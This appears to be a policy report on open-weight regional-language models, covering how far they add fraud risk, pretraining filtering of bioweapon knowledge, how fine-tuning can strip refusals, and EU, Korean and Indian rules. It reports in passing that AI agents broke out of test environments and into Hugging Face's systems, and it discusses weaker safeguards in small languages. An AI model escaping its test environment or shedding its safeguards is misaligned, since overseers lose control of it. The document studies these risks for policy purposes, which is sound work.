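If v is $200 and a human writer costs 50 cents per tailored conversation, the fraudster needs a success rate above 0.25% to profit. If a model cuts the cost to half a cent, the rate only has to be above 0.0025%. These figures are invented and leave out costs that a language model doesn't reduce, such as finding victims' phone numbers and moving the stolen money. Mass mailings benefit less from a model than tailored conversations do, because one person can write a single message and send it to a million people.

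Anyone can already harass people in their own language, so a model mainly increases the volume of harassment. An influence operation needs many posts that seem to come from different people. A fluent model can write them, but the operation also needs accounts and an audience.

Defences may be weaker in the same languages. Kapoor and colleagues point out that email filters catch phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) whether a person or a model wrote it. Filters can use the sender's address and the links as well as the wording, but classifiers that read the text need examples in the language. The guard models that Tasawong and colleagues tested did worse in Southeast Asian languages than in English. A shortage of Burmese examples would affect spam filters as well as guard models.

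Open models can also help defenders. A bank could train one to recognise scam messages in the local language without sending customers' messages to another company. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos, also quoted in the article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't change its defences that quickly. His objection also applies to fraud in small languages, where banks and police may have few people who can build such tools.

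Measuring the harm that open weights add requires comparing the model with its alternatives, which early studies often didn't do. In their review, Kapoor and colleagues found no evidence of marginal risk in either the phishing study or the disinformation study. The tests of SahabatAI and Sailor2 don't provide such evidence either, because they measured how often a model gave an unsafe answer in Sundanese and didn't test whether the answer would deceive a Sundanese reader better than a translated one. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists information operations among the manual tests of Apertus 1.5 before its release.

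Real misuse is hard to trace to a particular model. Kapoor and colleagues mention criminals' advertisements for AI hacking tools but say it was unclear whether the tools used open models. Investigators can't tell from a scam message in Javanese which model, if any, wrote it, and the developer has no usage records to check.

An experiment could measure how much a regional model adds to this threat. Researchers could ask volunteers who don't speak the language to write persuasive but harmless messages in it. One group would use a general open model and a translation program, and the other the regional model. Native speakers would then rate the messages without knowing which group wrote them. If the second group's messages were no more persuasive and took no less time to write, the regional model would add little. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025)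 recommends studies that compare people with and without AI help, and suggests comparing a new model with other language models, not only with the web.

### When the baseline moves

The main objection to marginal risk is that the comparison keeps changing. Each developer can point to the previous release and claim to add almost nothing, while the total danger grows. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of this "boiling frog" effect and adds that companies don't share a common baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* calls it a slippery slope to judge open releases only against earlier ones. If each of twenty releases raised the risk by just 2% over the one before, the total increase would be

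1.02²⁰ − 1 ≈ 49%

Assessors can answer this objection by also keeping a fixed reference point, such as the tools available in a particular year, and capping the total risk. The marginal comparison would then show what one release changes, and the fixed one would show how much the overall risk has grown. NTIA also rejects the idea that publishing another unsafe system is wise because others already exist.

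For weapons and hacking, the objection applies mainly to the largest general models, because their releases raise the baseline of what people can already do with open models, while a small Thai or Tamil model doesn't. For fraud in a poorly served language, regional developers raise the baseline themselves. The first fluent open model in Chichewa might add substantial risk, and the developer of the second could then claim that theirs adds none. The first developer in a language therefore has the most reason to test whether its model helps with fraud and influence operations before publishing it.

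### Filtering dangerous text out of pretraining

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous facts. Safety tuning teaches a model not to give an answer, but the knowledge remains in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing the facts from the pretraining data works better.

The team trained several English-language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of text. One model saw all the data. For the others, the team removed documents related to biological weapons:

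1. A program searched every document for terms from a list of biological vocabulary. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks.
2. In the two-stage version of the filter, a small classifier read the remaining documents and decided which to discard.

The filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the word search flagged, about 8% to 9% of the total.

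To measure the remaining knowledge, the team used WMDP-Bio, which has multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Random guessing scores 25%, but the team found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. It therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and there the filtered models scored about as low as random guessing. They showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

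The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the removed kind of text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods had withstood. Training on harmless encyclopedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics.

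A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone includes in the prompt or that it finds through a search tool. None of O'Brien and colleagues' defences withstood further training combined with supplied text. They admit that 300 million tokens isn't a large amount, though they think good data for such training may be hard to get. The WMDP datasets alone cost over $200,000 to make. The experiment covered one subject, used multiple-choice questions, and tested models that were weaker than others of their size.

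Filtering also works less well against harmful behaviour than against specific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that models from the *Safety Pretraining* project, whose developers had filtered out toxic and harmful text, didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can pick up behaviours such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything from almost any text. Fraud is closer to these behaviours, because a scam needs ordinary persuasive language, which a regional developer can't remove without ruining the model.

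A developer who adapts someone else's model can't filter its original training data or use other safety measures built into pretraining. Filtering the new Javanese or Hindi text prevents the adaptation from adding dangerous facts but doesn't remove those the original model has already learned. Gnani's filter for unsafe Indian-language documents, for example, didn't affect what Nvidia's base model had learned. Sarvam AI and the Apertus team could filter all their training data because they trained from scratch, though they would need word lists and classifiers in many languages.

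An adapter could instead choose a parent model whose developer has filtered its training data. O'Brien and colleagues' result with encyclopedia articles suggests that the protection might survive a language adaptation, but adaptations often use billions of tokens, far more than that test used. Choosing a parent is also hard. O'Brien and colleagues found that several large developers mention such filtering but don't say precisely what they removed or how they checked the result.

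### What speakers gain

NTIA's definition covers marginal benefits as well as marginal risks. One benefit of open weights is that outsiders can test a model in their own language without the developer's permission. They can also examine its internals, as Oppong and colleagues did when they measured signals of refusal in Hausa and Twi. Kapoor and colleagues add that providers of closed models regularly retire them, so nobody can repeat earlier tests. To find out why a model repeats a stereotype, however, researchers usually need the training data as well as the weights.

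Local people can also correct the problems they find. Azmi and colleagues could retrain Sailor2 on Indonesian safety data because its weights were public, and its unsafe answers fell sharply. With a closed model, they could only have reported the problem and waited for the developer to fix it. Kapoor and colleagues describe this as letting more people decide what a model may do. But open weights also let a government train a model to avoid criticizing its leaders, and let anyone remove the model's refusals altogether.

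Private use matters most where people handle confidential documents, as in a clinic. AISI adds that users can depend on a downloaded model because its provider can't change or discontinue it. Companies now sell open models on this basis. In October 2026 the French company Mistral launched Le Chonk, which it says lets governments and businesses keep control of their data (The Straits Times, *France’s Mistral unveils ‘Le Chonk’, its latest model in sovereign AI push*). But running a model locally keeps data private only if the clinic protects its own computers.

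Speakers benefit most from a regional release when commercial models handle their language badly. Zamir and colleagues' models for Chichewa and Māori did better than strong multilingual ones. For someone in Malawi who speaks no English, that difference may decide whether a chat model is useful at all. Mistral claims that Le Chonk can answer in more than 160 languages. If general models become fluent in small languages, a regional release will add less for both speakers and fraudsters.

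Critics can reply that a hosted service would provide much of this without giving up control. Speakers could chat in Māori, researchers could send test prompts, and the developer could still act against misuse. This is a good argument for a hosted trial before release, especially for the first fluent model in a language. Permanent hosting would rule out private use and retraining by outsiders, and someone would have to pay for the computers every month, which a team like Agaram's could hardly afford. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since users can get around their protections too. A hosted model that nobody has tested in Māori may fail in that language without anyone noticing.

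## What the law asks of those who publish or adapt weights

The European Union's AI Act covers anyone who supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU, even as a free download. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the July 2026 amendments marked, confirms that this applies wherever the developer is based. A team in Singapore or Bengaluru can therefore fall under the Act by uploading a model to a public site that Europeans use. Its duties depend mainly on how much computation it used for training, and not on which languages the model serves.

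### Which models and developers the EU rules cover

The Act calls a model general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. Because this is hard to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb. A language model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one calculation such as multiplying two decimal numbers. For many language models, a developer can estimate the total as

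C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

Most of the models in the earlier sections either exceed this threshold of 10²³ FLOP or descend from a model that does. Agaram, the small Tamil model, almost certainly falls below it. At the processor speed the Commission assumes in one of its examples, 10²³ FLOP would take about 56,000 hours on an Nvidia H100. Agaram's main pretraining run cost about $4,765, which would cover that many hours only if the H100 cost about 8 cents an hour.

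The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A site that only hosts the files isn't the provider. For a consortium like Amália's, the provider is usually the coordinator, but it may be the consortium itself.

It is less clear whether the Act applies to universities and public institutes. It covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free, and the Commission leaves this to be assessed case by case. When the Commission chose the 10²³ figure, it set aside several smaller models by academic and non-profit groups as unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. A university that publishes a Romansh model purely for research can therefore argue that it isn't a provider, though the argument is weaker if the university also sells services around the model.

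### What providers must do, and what openness removes

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the basic duties. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities, including how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found
- give documentation to companies that want to build on the model
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training
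- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

None of these duties requires a provider to test whether its model refuses harmful requests, in English or any other language. The provider must document the tests it ran, but it can choose which tests to run.

Open release removes the two documentation duties and the need for a representative. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required, because publishing weights doesn't necessarily reveal what a model was trained on. Amália's consortium and the Apertus team have published their data, so they should find the summary easy to write.

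To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, including its capabilities and limitations. AI Singapore discloses one such limitation when it states that its newer models haven't been aligned for safety. The exemption requires much less documentation than the full duties do, and it doesn't require evaluation results.

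The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying, as Apache 2.0 does. A model is disqualified if its licence bans commercial use or requires companies to get a separate licence once they have a certain number of users. The Commission accepts specific safety restrictions if they are proportionate and don't single out particular groups. AI Sweden's use policy for GPT-SW3 might meet these conditions in part, but its broad ban on anything outside "Lawful AI" is harder to defend as specific.

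A developer may use an access form to verify users for security, as long as it doesn't unfairly exclude people from certain countries. If the developer collects personal data for other purposes, the Commission treats this like charging a price, and the developer loses the exemption. Developers may sell hosted access alongside a free download, as Sarvam AI does.

### The presumption of systemic risk

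Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which are those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for a general-purpose model. Providers of such models must evaluate them, including with hostile prompts, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

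Apertus 70B, the larger of the first Swiss models, took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about two thirds of the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%. Even if the Swiss figure were too low by that much, the total would be

1.3 × 6.74 × 10²⁴ ≈ 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is still below 10²⁵. Sarvam 105B also appears to stay below it. If every one of its 105 billion parameters had worked on each of its 12 trillion pretraining tokens, pretraining would have taken about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

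When these developers train a model further, the compute they use is added to the model's earlier total. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, explains that any later training by the original provider belongs to the same model. Apertus 70B has 3.26 × 10²⁴ FLOP left below the threshold, enough to train on about 7.8 trillion more tokens. The total also includes compute used to generate training data with another model, if the developer doesn't publish that data.

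A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model isn't among the most capable, and the Commission can designate a model that is below the threshold. The Commission could in principle designate a regional model, but only if its capabilities or impact matched those of the most advanced models, and weak refusals in Sundanese wouldn't meet that test.

### When an adapter becomes a provider

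Many regional developers adapt someone else's model. The European Commission considers them providers of a new model only if their adaptation significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the adaptation took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

The Llama-based version of SEA-LION has roughly 8 billion parameters. It was first trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and a developer then trained it on about 200 billion more.

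Original: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Adaptation: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (200 × 10⁹) = 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

The adaptation used 1.3% as much computation as the original training. The number of parameters cancels out, so the developer can compare token counts alone. Reaching a third of the original computation would take 5 trillion tokens, 25 times as many as in the example, and few languages have that much text.

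If someone adapting a model can't find out or estimate how much computation went into training the original, the limit becomes a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. The 200-billion-token adaptation is below that too, as is Amália's continued pretraining, at about 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

With Evon, Gnani.AI comes closer to being a provider. The model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so processor time gives a better estimate of compute than the simple formula. Gnani reported about 52,000 processor-hours for continued pretraining and instruction tuning together. If the processors were H100s running at half their peak speed, the total was about 9.3 × 10²² FLOP. Gnani would then be a provider only if Nvidia had used less than 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train the original model. Half of peak speed is a generous assumption, so Gnani's true total is probably lower.

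The Commission expects few adapters, for now, to reach the threshold of a third of the original model's training compute. According to its FAQ, they become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", and even then their duties cover only the changes they made and the new training data. If they publish under an open licence, the documentation duties don't apply, but they must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of the added training text.

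Training computation is a reasonable measure of how much a model may have learned, but a poor measure of how much its refusals have changed. In Hawkins and colleagues' experiment, Gemma-3-4B fulfilled four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after training on 1,000 harmless examples. Even at a generous 1,000 tokens per example, that training would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than a millionth of the lowest limit. Someone who removes refusals on purpose would also fall far below that limit, as would someone who republishes a model with different default instructions without training it.

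This leaves a gap, because any documents the original developer has to write describe the model before it was adapted. Whoever adapts the model changes its language and perhaps what it refuses, but usually has no duties as a model provider.

The Commission could answer that it deliberately chose a high limit because most of the thousands of people who fine-tune models could not keep up documentation meant for large companies. A low limit would fall hardest on developers working in small languages, who have the least money. But a duty to publish the results of one refusal test, run before and after adaptation, would take far less work than documenting a whole model.

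The guidelines aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, and a court could decide that a small change with serious effects makes whoever adapted the model a provider. For now, the Commission bases its enforcement on the one-third rule.

### Duties of those who run a model

Someone who puts a published model into use can have two roles under the Act. A company that builds a chat service and offers it under its own name is the provider of an AI system. An organisation that uses such a system in its work is a deployer in the Act's narrower sense. A person who runs a model for private purposes is neither, although criminal law still applies to them.

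The Act's transparency rules have applied to chat services since 2 August 2026, as the law firm COBALT notes. A company must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated text, images and sound in a way that software can detect. Systems already on the market got more time for marking, but the other transparency duties were not delayed, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

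The stricter duties apply to high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a job, a school place or a loan. The July 2026 amendments postponed these duties, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, puts the delay for these uses at 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027.

The rules for high-risk systems come closest to requiring tests in a particular language. Providers will have to test these systems against measures suited to the intended purpose, and use data that takes account of the setting in which people will use them. It would be hard to argue that English tests satisfy this for a system that assesses Portuguese job applications. An organisation that puts an ordinary chat model to a high-risk use can become the provider of a high-risk system. A general chatbot in Portuguese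 is not high-risk, however, and these rules do not require its operator to check how it answers requests for help with a crime.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned the sale and use of systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, whatever the size of the model. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban matters more for image models than for the text models in the earlier sections.

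The table summarises who has which duties when a model is openly licensed and has no systemic risk.

| Party | What it controls | Main duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | First training, licence, first safety tuning | Copyright policy, summary of training content |
| Adapter below one third | New language data, often the final refusals | None as a model provider |
| Adapter above one third | The same | Copyright policy and summary, for the added training only |
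| Company offering a chat service | Guard models, instructions, access | Telling users, marking output; testing if the use is high-risk |
| Organisation using the service | Purpose, staff, human review | Some disclosure; oversight if the use is high-risk |

The guidelines don't cover civil liability. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, so people can claim compensation if a defect injures them. The directive leaves out free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product can be liable for the result. A clinic's supplier therefore can't avoid liability just by blaming the volunteers who published the Tamil model it used.

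### Enforcement since August 2026

The provider duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Now it can request information, test a model itself, demand changes or a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would not reach private copies of published weights. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as GPT-SW3 and Lucie, have until August 2027 to comply.

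The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned the safety of advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Open developers must still publish this summary, so for them a missing summary is a more immediate legal problem than a missing safety test.

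By November, the Commission had moved on to questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about specific incidents in which their AI agents had broken out of test environments. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that information requests always come first and that formal investigations are possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She admitted that her officials had learned of some cases from the press. If regulators miss incidents at the largest companies, they are unlikely to notice a fall in refusals in a Greek or Maltese model unless someone reports it. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, and these could receive such a report.

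### South Korea and India

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users when a product relies on generative AI and to label its output. Those that use AI in "high-impact" areas, such as health care, hiring and lending, must also manage the risks and provide human oversight. The government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

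The Act also requires developers of systems above a training threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life. That threshold is ten times the EU's and about 15 times what Apertus 70B used. Shin and Hwang's Korean versions of Llama and Qwen, which became much less safe after instruction tuning, would fall far below it. Even above the threshold, the Act doesn't specify that developers must test in Korean.

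The Korean government has also given selected companies computing power and data to build national models, and dropped some of the companies after comparing results. Its best-known target is for the models to reach at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. A performance target alone gives a company no reason to test what its model refuses, though the organisers can add safety to the comparisons and the contracts may contain terms that the law doesn't.

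India relies on guidance. The electronics ministry's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 recommend using existing laws, such as those on data protection and online platforms, rather than passing a general AI law. They call for a risk assessment framework that reflects Indian conditions and give the country's AI Safety Institute a role in research and testing. Because the guidelines are voluntary, a developer can publish a model in Hindi or Tamil without any safety test.

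In March 2024 the ministry took a stricter approach, telling online platforms to get government permission before offering under-tested AI models to the public. Start-ups objected, and about two weeks later the ministry replaced the demand with advice to label such models as possibly unreliable.

The IndiaAI Mission could set its own conditions, since developers such as Sarvam AI depend on it for computing power. Part of the mission funds work on safe and trusted AI, including research on bias. Sarvam wrote safety data for India-specific risks, but this doesn't show that its funding required it. Neither country's law calls for safety tests in the national language. The main safety duty in Korea's enforceable rules applies only to much larger models, and developers can ignore India's advice, which covers models of every size.

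### The July 2026 letter

In the United States, the debate has been over whether to restrict or support open weights. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published an open letter to policymakers, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The Chinese company Moonshot AI had presented its open model Kimi K3 a week earlier, as NDTV Profit's *Kimi Effect* notes. Washington was considering tighter controls at the time, and two days before the companies' letter, more than 200 start-ups had sent their own letter against restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

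The signatories ask for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, public investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They argue that open weights increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They also admit that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They don't think this justifies a ban, because closed models can fail too and defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

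Many of the letter's signatories also have a commercial interest in open models. Shepard (2026) points out in Fortune that wider use of these models would sell more chips for companies like Nvidia. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that the letter first had 25 signatories, not including OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The August version lists OpenAI and Google, but still not Anthropic.

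The signatories' safety argument depends on outsiders who examine the models and report what they find. Thousands of people may do this for a popular English-language model, but the evidence for Javanese so far comes from a few research teams. The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible where people measure harm, but nobody has measured it for most regional languages, so a lack of tests would become a reason to have no protections. The public money they request for evaluation tools could help fill this gap if some of it went to languages other than English.

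### Whether a model anyone can change is sovereign

Governments outside the United States often cite "sovereignty" to justify spending on open models. Entrepreneur's opinion piece *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* gives the fullest version of this argument. Whoever holds the weights decides when to replace the model, where to run it and who sees the data. Using computers in Europe doesn't guarantee that control, because American law can require an American provider to hand over data it stores there. With open weights, a ministry can move the same model to a local company or to its own machines.

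The doubters mentioned by The Indian Express after Sarvam's release are thinking of exclusive control, which an open licence gives up. Apache 2.0 doesn't grant trademark rights, so the state can protect the model's name but not its behaviour.

For a tax office that wants to process letters in Portuguese, keeping access to a model matters far more than denying it to others. Exclusive control would matter if the model contained secrets or had unusual capabilities, and a state would then have good reason not to publish it. The small models in the earlier sections don't appear to have either.

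A government that relies on a downloaded model must also be able to correct the model's mistakes. This requires people who can retrain the model and test it in the regional language. A ministry that can do neither will have to wait for a new version from a domestic developer or a new parent model from abroad. For this kind of sovereignty, funding local testers may be worth as much as funding another training run.

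### Tests as a condition of public money

A public funder has the most influence before the weights are published, while it can still withhold payment, because it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. It could ask each developer to publish two results for every language the model officially supports: how often it answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Developers who adapt an existing model would also report both results for the original.

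Anyone can remove the refusals afterwards, but the results would still tell ordinary users whether they need a guard model. A stronger objection is that the funder would help decide what counts as harmful. A government could include criticism of its leaders among the requests a model must refuse, much as the SeaLLMs team treated some political questions as unsafe. Publishing the test prompts would let outsiders see this, but developers could then train on them, so the funder would have to keep some back or replace them regularly.

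Requiring a pass mark would be stricter than requiring publication of the results. It would keep the worst models from being released with public money, but it could leave a language without any open model if the only team working on it failed. A funder could instead require a hosted trial when results are poor or when the model is the first fluent one in its language.
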